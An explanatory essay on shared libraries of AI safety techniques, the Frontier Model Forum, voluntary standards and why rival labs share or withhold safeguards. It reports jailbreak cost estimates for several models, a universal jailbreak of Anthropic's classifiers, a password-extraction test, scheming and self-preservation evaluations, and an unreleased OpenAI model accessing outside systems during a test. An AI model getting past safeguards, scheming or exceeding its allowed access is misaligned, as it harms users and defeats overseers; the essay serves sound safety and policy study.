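# Shared Libraries of AI Safety Techniques and the Limits of Voluntary Standards

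## What a shared safety library is and where the idea came from

A shared safety library is a maintained collection of methods for reducing the risks from AI models, with evidence and instructions, that several developers can use. In July 2023, four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. They said in their joint announcement that the Forum would develop "a public library of solutions to support industry best practices and standards" (Anthropic, 2023). Under this plan, a company that found a way to stop its model from helping someone plan a poisoning would add the method to the library, where its rivals could find it. Methods that proved effective could eventually become common practice.

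These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, so the list changes as that limit moves. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes "frontier model" as a label whose meaning shifts and which legislators have tied to the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in the laws of California and New York. The Frontier Model Forum uses performance instead. In 2023 its founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that definition excludes every existing model. The Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be some months behind the leader and still qualify. The Forum chose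 this broad wording so that more firms could contribute.

### How a method becomes a law

The car seat belt is a safety technique that eventually became part of the law, and each stage of its history has a counterpart in AI. In AI, a safety technique is any method of training, testing, monitoring, restricting or securing a model that lowers the risk from it. One example is a filter that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes. Because the filter operates while the model is in use, it is also a safeguard.

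A best practice is a way of working that informed practitioners recommend but nobody is required to follow. Doctors were urging carmakers to fit seat belts as standard in the 1930s, according to a timeline by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation. Nash was the first carmaker to offer factory-fitted lap belts, in 1949, and Ford and Chrysler followed in the mid-1950s.

Advice of this kind leaves the details open. When Consumer Reports tested lap belts in 1956, many failed basic checks of safety and durability, so a carmaker could do what the doctors asked and still sell a bad belt. A voluntary standard fills in the details with an agreed written specification that no law requires anyone to meet. For lap belts, it specifies what a sound belt has to withstand. In the 1960s, American automotive engineers worked with the government's National Bureau of Standards on minimum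 standards for belts.

A binding regulation is a rule that a public authority can enforce with penalties. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, required seat belts in all new passenger cars from 1 January 1968. A regulation may repeat a standard word for word, but in trade law compliance is voluntary for a standard and mandatory for a regulation (World Trade Organization [WTO], 2017).

Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which crosses both lap and chest, in 1959. It took out what the Volvo Owners Club calls an open patent, so that any rival could use the design for free. In 1966 Congress passed a road-safety act that, according to NHTSA, required the first federal standards to follow existing ones as far as possible. The federal belt rule drew on laws that 32 states already had.

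Adoption was still slow. Federal regulators did not require the integrated three-point belt in front seats until 1973, fourteen years after Volvo gave the design away, and even then most people left it unfastened. Observed use rose from 19 percent in 1976 to 58 percent in 1994, after New York and then 28 more states had made wearing a belt compulsory. Other things changed in those years too, so the laws may not account for the whole increase. The lag is relevant to AI because a developer can also have a good safeguard and leave it switched off.

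One AI practice, the safety framework, has followed most of the same path in three years. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

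Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as giving bioweapon instructions that are too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine finds. Anthropic placed its own model, Claude, at this level. Level 3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that can act on their own to a limited degree. The company promised unusually strong security for level 3 models, and promised not to deploy one if expert testers trying to misuse it found any meaningful risk of catastrophe. If its models advanced faster than its safety measures, it would have to pause training more powerful ones.

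Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models, with originating the approach, and hoped that other developers would adopt it and compete on safety. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 many companies agreed to write similar policies. The British government also recommended the practice to developers, using the same name as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

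The written standard is still being developed. INCITS, a committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) to write information technology standards, has taken up a framework for managing the risks specific to frontier AI. It was looking for contributors in June 2026, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), by the Forum's executive director, counts the project among the efforts to standardise safety frameworks.

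By August 2026, three US states had laws on safety frameworks, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). They passed these laws before the United States had a finished standard for what a good framework contains, so the order that seat belts followed (technique, advice, standard, law) is only a rough guide here.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company still describes as voluntary, lists five revisions between October 2024 and April 2026. A developer that copied the original 2023 text would now have an outdated version. Any library of such methods would also go out of date without updates, which is why the definition calls for a *maintained* collection.

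### The Frontier Model Forum

The four founders launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The commitments explain the timing, because in them the companies undertook to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices. The text appears in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*.

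Besides the library of solutions, the founders promised a "public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks", which are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They planned to work on the tests in the coming year, with a "strong focus initially" on developing and sharing them. They set no date for the solutions and did not define the term. The difference matters in practice because a test can show that a model gives useful help to someone making a weapon, but the developer still needs a way to prevent the model from giving that help.

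The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and trade associations. Its members fund it through fees, and it does not lobby. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The Forum has had six members since then, all American companies.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A member must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to the public, disclose its guidelines for dealing with those risks, and have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's release. It must support outside research and commit to paying towards the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The terms leave the content of the guidelines to each company.

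The founders also promised an Advisory Board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". Today, an operating board of the members' representatives oversees the Forum. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one person from each company, and at least four of the six hold posts in policy or global affairs. The firms that would contribute to a library, and whose products it would be used to judge, therefore also govern the body that promised it.

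The Forum has three mandates. It identifies best practices and supports the development of standards. It advances the science of frontier AI safety and security, partly through a research fund. It also helps industry, government, academia and civil society share information, and its members have a separate confidential agreement for sharing among themselves. In 2023 the founders also aimed to support applications of AI to problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, but the current mandates do not include this. The word "library" does not appear in them either, although the mandate on best practices includes much of what a shared library would do.

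The Forum focuses on large-scale dangers to public safety and security, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. A library with that scope would include methods for keeping a model from helping a bioterrorist, but perhaps little on biased hiring tools or bad medical advice.

### What "library" can mean

The founders' phrase could describe several quite different things. Suppose a developer has built a filter that screens questions about dangerous pathogens before they reach its model.

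In the simplest sense, a library is a set of documents. Its entry on the filter would be a paper on why developers use such filters and what to consider when building one. The Forum's issue briefs and technical reports are a library in this sense. Documents are easy to share and can leave out trade secrets, but every reader has to build the filter from scratch.

Programmers use the word "library" for working code that they can call on in their own programs. A library of tools would hold the filter itself, or the test questions for checking it. The Forum's research fund has paid for some tests of this kind. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote to measure how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research. It has 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, and is available to safety teams, regulators and academic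 researchers.

Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, assembled about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous was still pending when the Forum issued its annual report in December 2025. A *public* library may be unable to hold some of the most useful tools. Sharing is less restricted in cybersecurity, at least for defensive tools. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia and an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, introduced several open-source security tools in August 2026.

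The most demanding kind of library is a catalogue of tested methods with evidence. Its entry on the filter would record how many dangerous questions the filter caught, on which models, how many harmless questions it blocked by mistake, and who did the checking. A developer could then compare the filter with another method before adopting either.

Comparisons of this kind need common measures. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have made a start by together building a scale for rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards to get help with a cyberattack. Amazon said in a statement the Forum published that the industry had previously lacked an agreed way to assess the impact of such failures.

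A shared safety library in the full sense is a catalogue of this last kind, with working tools attached where that is safe. The evidence would also connect the library to standards. Nobody can audit a company against the advice "use a good filter" until there is an agreed measure of a good filter. Whether the founders have kept their 2023 promise therefore depends a good deal on which kind of library we think they meant.

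### Two open questions

Rival companies may not be able to build such a catalogue and keep it current. Each contributor would spend money and give away knowledge to make its competitors' products safer, and a company that contributed nothing could still read the public entries.

The effect on legislation is just as uncertain. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the commitments the White House announced in July 2023 a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations", in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seat belts went from voluntary to legally required. But an industry that appears to have its risks under control can also remove the pressure for a law, which is called forestalling.

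In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own standards body without government oversight, after an earlier plan for a federally supervised one stalled (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Can competitors maintain a shared set of safety techniques, and if so, does that make binding rules more or less likely?

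## What labs already publish and what a usable entry contains

AI companies have published a good deal about their safety techniques since 2023, and outside groups have begun to collect and compare this material. Most of it lacks the detail another developer would need to copy the techniques. The main exceptions are tools for testing models.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

By the end of July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. At least six of the briefs deal with testing. Only one has "mitigations" (the Forum's word for protective measures) in its title, and it covers biological misuse. The technical reports are about putting safety frameworks into practice. When the Forum introduced the series, it wrote that developers broadly agree on the structure of a framework but differ in how they carry it out, and it hoped the reports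 would support common standards.

*Frontier Mitigations*, a June 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, is the closest thing to a library of solutions. The Forum sorts its members' techniques into five types and admits weaknesses in most of them.

Capability limitation means keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, or try to erase the knowledge after training (unlearning). But the same biology helps people develop vaccines, so heavy filtering makes the model worse at medicine. A model may also piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources, and further training on a small dataset can restore the erased knowledge.

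Behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to use it harmfully. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward the kinds of answers that people or other AI systems prefer. According to the Forum, a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo this training. Too much of the training produces a model that refuses to answer ordinary medical questions. The Forum concedes that the field "currently lacks reliable methods to assess alignment effectiveness".

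Detection and intervention covers filters and monitors that operate while people use the model. Many of these are classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. The Forum compares three ways to build one:

- A developer can instruct an existing language model to judge each message. This takes little work to set up but is expensive to run.
- Training a dedicated classifier takes longer and usually costs less to run.
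- A probe is cheaper still. It reads the model's internal calculations instead of its words, adds almost no delay, and can sometimes pick up trouble when the text looks innocent. Developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

Access controls include checking users' identities and running the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The last type is help for outside defenders, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

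Another developer could act on parts of the report without asking the authors. It contains a sample instruction for the simplest kind of classifier and names ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, downloadable classifiers from Google and Meta. For most techniques, though, it gives no detection rates, cost figures or training data. An engineer can learn that probes are cheaper than trained classifiers, but not how much cheaper or how their accuracy compares.

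### Guidelines from OpenAI and the British government

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Six weeks later the company published guidelines for such runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

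Bu's (卜) article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a "dissent report", to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

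Another lab could quickly copy the dissent report and the vetoes, because they need only people and a rule. The monitoring is harder to copy. The guidelines call for a system that catches a high share of known types of misbehaviour, but Bu gives no figure for that share or for the deadline on alerts. In November OpenAI added *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its practice from research to public release.

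Two weeks after OpenAI's guidelines, the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute warned that rapid progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially since dangers now appear while a model is still in development. It wants to work with companies on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it does not seek to impose requirements. It would have trouble imposing them because it has no legal power even to make companies share their models for testing, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

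A developer can learn from the statement what the institute considers urgent. But the institute and the companies still have to develop the practices, so a developer that wants something ready to use will have to join the work or wait for it to be finished.

### Comparisons and catalogues

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing non-profit METR, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies across nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for models in use. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

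METR quotes the policies at length, with page numbers, so a company could draft its first framework from the comparison without contacting anyone. The company would have suitable wording but would not know whose safeguards work. Some of the wording has also become outdated since December 2025. OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework in May to show how its practices match the laws of California and the EU, and by August, according to eWeek, it was rewriting its safety rules.

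A team led by the Prague researcher Tomáš Gavenčiak wants to catalogue the techniques themselves. It is raising money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, to build an "AI safety stack". The prototype covers about 300 techniques and 2,000 sources, and the team estimates that 30,000 documents would cover more than 90 percent of the relevant public information. Each item would have a label for the kind of evidence behind it, such as measured, self-reported or best guess. The team would also record what it looked for and didn't find, which it calls a "negative map".

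Gavenčiak's team expects its biggest problem to be that outsiders mostly do not know which techniques companies use in their closed models. The team's catalogue is intended mainly for researchers, funders, evaluators and policy analysts. An engineer at a rival developer could use it to find the right paper, but would then depend on how much detail that paper includes.

### Open testing tools

Other labs can use open testing tools straight away. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for testing language models, in 2024. Its code is public, and later projects such as *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) cite it. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. In October 2026 the institute introduced Transect, which helps testers follow what an AI agent did and check their reading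 of it against the transcript.

Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, automates more of the process. One AI model plays the user in simulated conversations with the model under test, and another model grades the results.

A developer can download these tools and run them on its own model without asking anyone. The tools show how the model behaves, but the developer has to fix any problems. The Forum's founders promised both tests and solutions in 2023, and so far the tests are much easier to reuse than the solutions.

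### What an entry has to contain

For an engineer looking for a better filter, a library entry should start with the problem the filter addresses, including who might cause the harm and how skilled they are. Excerpts collected by METR show that companies' own risk labels are a poor guide to this. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons when it gives meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. Microsoft's "High" also includes a model that helps someone with a doctorate develop a novel threat, which is closer to OpenAI's top level, "Critical". A filter built for one company's "High" may therefore face more skilled attackers at another company.

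The engineer also needs to know which models the technique protected in tests, which other safeguards were running, who attacked them and for how long. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards both separately and together. Testing them separately helps locate a weakness, while testing them together can reveal failures that occur only in combination. The entry should describe the method in enough detail for the engineer to rebuild it, although companies may withhold some details for commercial or security reasons.

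A technique's measured effect means little unless the entry also reports its drawbacks, since a filter that blocked everything would catch every dangerous request. If 100 of a million requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly blocks 0.38 percent of the rest will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 3,800 harmless ones. If that error rate falls to 0.05 percent, the filter will block only about 500 harmless ones. Such small differences can decide whether a company leaves its filter on, and so can the computing cost of running it.

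Developers also lack a common way to measure a technique's effect. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, warns that there is "no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards are effective" or how they compare across models. For now, an entry would have to include the test along with the score.

A list of known failures saves the next developer from rediscovering them. A version number shows which system the evidence is about, and a named maintainer keeps the entry up to date.

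The entry also needs a condition for withdrawing it. OpenAI's guidelines have a similar rule for training runs. According to Bu, if someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate its plan for pausing every affected run. For a filter, the condition might be a confirmed bypass that the maintainer cannot fix within a month.

### A worked entry: Anthropic's classifiers

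Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented safeguards, so they are a good test of how much of an entry someone can fill in from public information. Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, about what content to allow and restrict. A language model then generates examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off midway.

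*Frontier Mitigations* covers the classifiers in a few sentences. In it, the Frontier Model Forum says they withstood universal jailbreaks during thousands of hours of attacks by people. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on most dangerous questions in a subject. The engineer has to get figures from what Anthropic published with its two papers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

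| Field | First version, January 2025 | Second version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Universal jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same |
| Models and conditions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; over 3,000 hours of human attack on a prototype and 10,000 machine-written attacks on an improved system | Anthropic's own models; over 1,700 hours of human attack |
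| Method | Written rules, generated examples, separate classifiers for requests and answers | A cheap probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to stronger classifiers that read request and answer together |
| Measured effect | Success rate of machine-written attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
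| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of traffic |
| Known failures | A universal jailbreak in a public test, February 2025 | The one serious weakness |
| Maintainer | Anthropic, for its own products | The same |
| Condition for withdrawal | None | None |

The 2025 column shows why the version matters. Human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. The low refusal rate comes from the improved system, which Anthropic first tested with machine-written attacks. Quoting the two results together would imply that one filter had achieved both, which Anthropic had not yet shown. In the public test, people attacked the improved system, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The Forum's report came out more than four months later and mentions only the favorable result.

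The 2026 figures weaken the argument that such filters are too expensive to run. They do not directly show how much safer the second version is, because one headline result is the share of machine-written attacks that succeeded and the other is the number of weaknesses that people found.

The entry is still incomplete for a competitor. The papers explain how to build the classifiers but do not include the trained classifiers, so a competitor would have to write its own rules, generate its own examples and repeat the tests. A capable developer could do this without asking Anthropic, but it would have no outside maintainer to turn to when the filter failed and no agreed point at which to stop trusting it.

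### Which techniques to admit

A library also needs a rule for choosing its entries. In July 2026, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI offered a strict one with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that a frontier model should be able to withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that FAR.AI built the standard "entirely from defenses that peer developers have already deployed".

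FAR.AI published a comparison of four models at the same time. It ran the same attacks on each under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests on a given subject.

xAI's Grok 4.5 did worst. Finding an attack that worked in every subject cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000.

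These prices assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools. An expert would probably find more jailbreaks, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also deliberately excluded some attacks from the test, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses that it did not look for. Still, the gap between the models is too large for small errors in the estimates to explain.

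FAR.AI's rule makes it hard for a company to call a defence impossible, because a competitor already runs it. The rule also directs attention to problems that a library can help with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts have no consensus from those where they appear to agree but implementation falls short. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence. If so, Grok's problem is one of implementation, and good instructions from a rival could help xAI fix it.

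The rule leaves out any technique that no company has deployed yet, however promising. It also ties the standard to what the leading companies have chosen to do, so the standard will omit any danger they all neglect. FAR.AI tests whether outsiders can misuse a model, while OpenAI and the UK institute now also worry about what models do during training. Some of the defences will not suit a developer that lets anyone download its model, because a user who runs the model at home can switch off a separate filter.

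Applying the rule also requires knowing which defences companies use. FAR.AI points out that the necessary defences are publicly described and already in use, but Gavenčiak's team expects to find little information about deployment in closed models. A library could admit proven defences to its core and list newer ones separately, with evidence labels like those his team proposes on Manifund.

### Whether techniques work on other models

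A technique tuned to one model may not work on another. Developers usually have to retrain probes even for the same model's next version. Training a model to behave well raises a similar doubt, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it is difficult to tell how well current methods will scale to more advanced systems.

Classifiers that read text are less tied to one model because they need only the model's input and output text, which is why Google and Meta can offer theirs for general use. A classifier's accuracy may still change when it is used with another model, since that model has different users and phrases its answers differently.

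In FAR.AI's comparison, two rival companies achieved strong protection, so success does not seem to depend on some peculiarity of Claude. The comparison does not establish FAR.AI's more optimistic claim that every other developer now has "a proven path to the same level of protection", because FAR.AI tested finished products, each with its own safeguards, and did not move a defence from one model to another. Anthropic's papers do not show whether a defence transfers between models either, because Anthropic tested its classifiers on its own models. A direct test would use the same classifier with all four models and repeat the attacks.

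The objection is a reason to write entries carefully, not to give up on a library. A company can reuse another's recipe for a probe, but not the trained probe itself. Measured results apply only to the model and conditions that produced them, so each new user has to measure again. An entry could mark the steps that the next developer must repeat. For a probe, these would be retraining and retesting. For a text classifier, they might only be retesting and adjusting how suspicious a message must be before the classifier blocks it.

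Procedures such as OpenAI's dissent report need no retraining, but it is much harder to measure whether a dissent report prevents an accident than whether a filter blocks a request.

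## Why competing labs share safety techniques or hold them back

A lab that shares a safety technique does the work alone, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can leave a shared library empty even when every lab would be better off if they all contributed.

### The contribution game

Suppose that five labs compete and the first has a good filter. If it writes the filter up for the others, it loses 3 units in engineers' time and advantage over its rivals. Each of the other four labs gains 2 by using the filter. The first lab gains 1, because the filter makes a serious accident less likely, and such an accident at any lab would damage the whole industry. Together the labs gain 9 and lose 3, but the first lab bears the entire loss and gains only 1, so it ends up 2 units worse off.

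Suppose each of the five labs now decides whether to write up one technique. If all five do, each lab gains 8 from its rivals' four entries and 1 from its own, and gives up 3, for a net gain of 6. A lab's gain from abstaining depends on who may read the library.

| If the other four labs contribute | A lab that contributes nets | A lab that abstains nets |
|---|---|---|
| Only contributors may read | 6 | 0 |
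| Anyone may read | 6 | 8 |

In a public library, a lab can read its rivals' entries whether or not it writes one, so not writing one always leaves it 2 better off. Reading without contributing is called free-riding. If every lab reasons this way, nobody writes an entry and each of the five ends up with 0 instead of 6.

Closing the library to non-contributors removes the temptation to use it without contributing, but such a library is hard to start. A lab that contributes alone has no other lab's techniques to read and loses at least 2. It breaks even with one other contributor and comes out ahead only with two or more. At least three labs therefore have to commit at about the same time, which an industry body can arrange.

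A closed library can also shut out the developers who need it most. xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break in FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, and xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If only Forum members could read the library, xAI would have to find the known defences elsewhere. The Forum's founders promised a public library, which xAI and every smaller developer could use, but competing labs have the least reason to contribute to one that is open to everyone.

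Labs do publish some techniques without being promised anything in return, as Anthropic did when it explained how to build its classifiers. In those cases, the lab presumably expects to gain more than it loses. Whether a lab shares a technique depends on what makes up those gains and losses.

### What a lab weighs

The benefit in the game is avoiding an accident that hurts everyone, and OpenAI has appealed to it. In September 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He cited airlines as a precedent for rivals helping each other, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

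Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that sharing methods also lets labs adopt effective techniques faster and avoid repeating each other's research. Joint testing can reveal dangers that one lab would miss on its own.

Labs also publish safety techniques to build their reputations, since strong safeguards can attract customers and staff. But a lab gains little by announcing that its filter failed, even though the failure may be the most useful part of its library entry for everyone else.

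Trade secrets give labs a reason to hold techniques back. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently invited outside reviewers to work in their offices, and both fear that the reviewers could carry secrets to rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Precautions under discussion include having lab staff watch the reviewers and barring reviewers from working at two labs at once. If labs are this wary of reviewers they chose themselves, they will probably be at least as careful about what they share directly with a competitor.

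Some safety techniques also make a model more capable. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can keep it from doing harm, but also makes it a better product. A lab that shares such a method may strengthen a rival's business and help the whole industry build more dangerous models sooner.

Details can help attackers too. Someone who knows exactly how a filter recognises a dangerous question can rephrase the question to avoid it.

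Legal risk may also discourage labs from sharing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article on an investment site, points out that a rival's warning creates a written record of a known risk. Elon Musk said that if a lab released a model after such a warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Labs that develop a technique together might also share the blame if it fails. Felstead adds that fear of competition law may deter even beneficial cooperation, although Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption.

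### Which practices are risky to share

The drawbacks of sharing vary widely by practice. Rules for how people act reveal little about a model, so they are less sensitive than knowledge of the model itself.

| Practice | Risk of sharing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment procedures | Low | They describe how to look for dangers and need not reveal what a lab found |
| Staff background checks, and rules that stop any one employee from releasing a model alone | Low | They contain almost nothing about how the model works |
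| Procedures for outside audits and for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | Low | The general method is useful without the weaknesses it uncovered |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Higher | Results can alert rivals to abilities worth copying |
| Alignment techniques | Higher | They are hard to separate from methods that improve the model |
| Detailed cybersecurity measures | Higher | They can show a thief where to look |
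| Incident reports | Mixed | Everyone can learn from them, but they may reveal capabilities or become evidence in a lawsuit |

A library could start with the low-risk rows almost immediately. Labs would lose little by publishing a procedure for background checks, so the cost of contributing would be well below 3. But the low-risk practices do not fix a weak filter. The techniques that would most help a struggling developer tend to be in the riskier rows, and a library needs some control over who can read those.

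### Tiered access

Tiered access means giving some readers more detail than others. Cybersecurity specialists already do this, often publishing general advice and keeping detailed instructions for direct exchanges or closed groups.

For example, the public tier could describe the problem a filter addresses, the test conditions, the measured effect and the drawbacks. Labs that contribute would also get the filter's code and training examples. The most restricted tier would hold dangerous test questions and unfixed bypasses, and only the affected labs and government testers would have access to it.

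In the game, this arrangement keeps most of the incentive to contribute. Suppose a non-contributor gains 1 from each of the four entries, partly by reading the public summary and partly because its rivals have fewer accidents. It nets 4, while a contributor still nets 6. The incentive disappears if the non-contributor's gain rises to 1.5 per entry, so the public tier can be informative but must leave some details out.

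However, an independent researcher who sees only the summary cannot repeat the test, and the public cannot tell whether members are contributing or free-riding. The Forum's agreement for sharing information among its members already has this problem because, as Felstead notes, very few details of how it works are public.

Such controls can spread from technical secrets to reviewers' findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company should have no power to edit reviewers' main findings before publication, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over publication. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

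Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. According to Stan, it usually removes secret details and allows reviewers to say when the cuts were large. A library could also disclose large cuts. If each public entry stated what kind of information was missing and who had checked the full version, readers would at least know how much they were taking on trust.

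### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited kind of sharing. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models to prevent those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

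OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Instruction hierarchy** is whether a model puts its developer's rules above a user's requests. One test hid a password in the model's instructions and used various tricks to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly. On a broader test of conflicting instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3.
- **Jailbreaking** went less well for Claude, which resisted attacks less successfully than o3 and o4-mini.
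- **Hallucination** is stating false things as fact. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. The OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.
- **Scheming** is secretly working against the people in charge. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned step by step before answering than when it did not.

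Anthropic looked at how models handled misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests.

OpenAI concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally did best. The results for o4-mini and Opus 4 were exceptions, so a developer could not assume that turning on reasoning would make a model safer.

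The scores are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models better than Anthropic's. It also warned that the tests were deliberately difficult, so the scores do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. For the test of conflicting instructions, human testers had found attacks that worked on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them on Claude. Claude may have had different weaknesses that nobody looked for. In one jailbreaking test, errors by the automatic grader caused the apparent gap between Claude and o3.

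The results also dated quickly, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before it published them. And the companies exchanged only test results, not safeguards.

Still, the exercise was useful, and OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run. It thought that more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier. Each company also tested situations that the other had not focused on, such as whistleblowing in Anthropic's tests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports another expected benefit, that business customers could use the results to choose between models.

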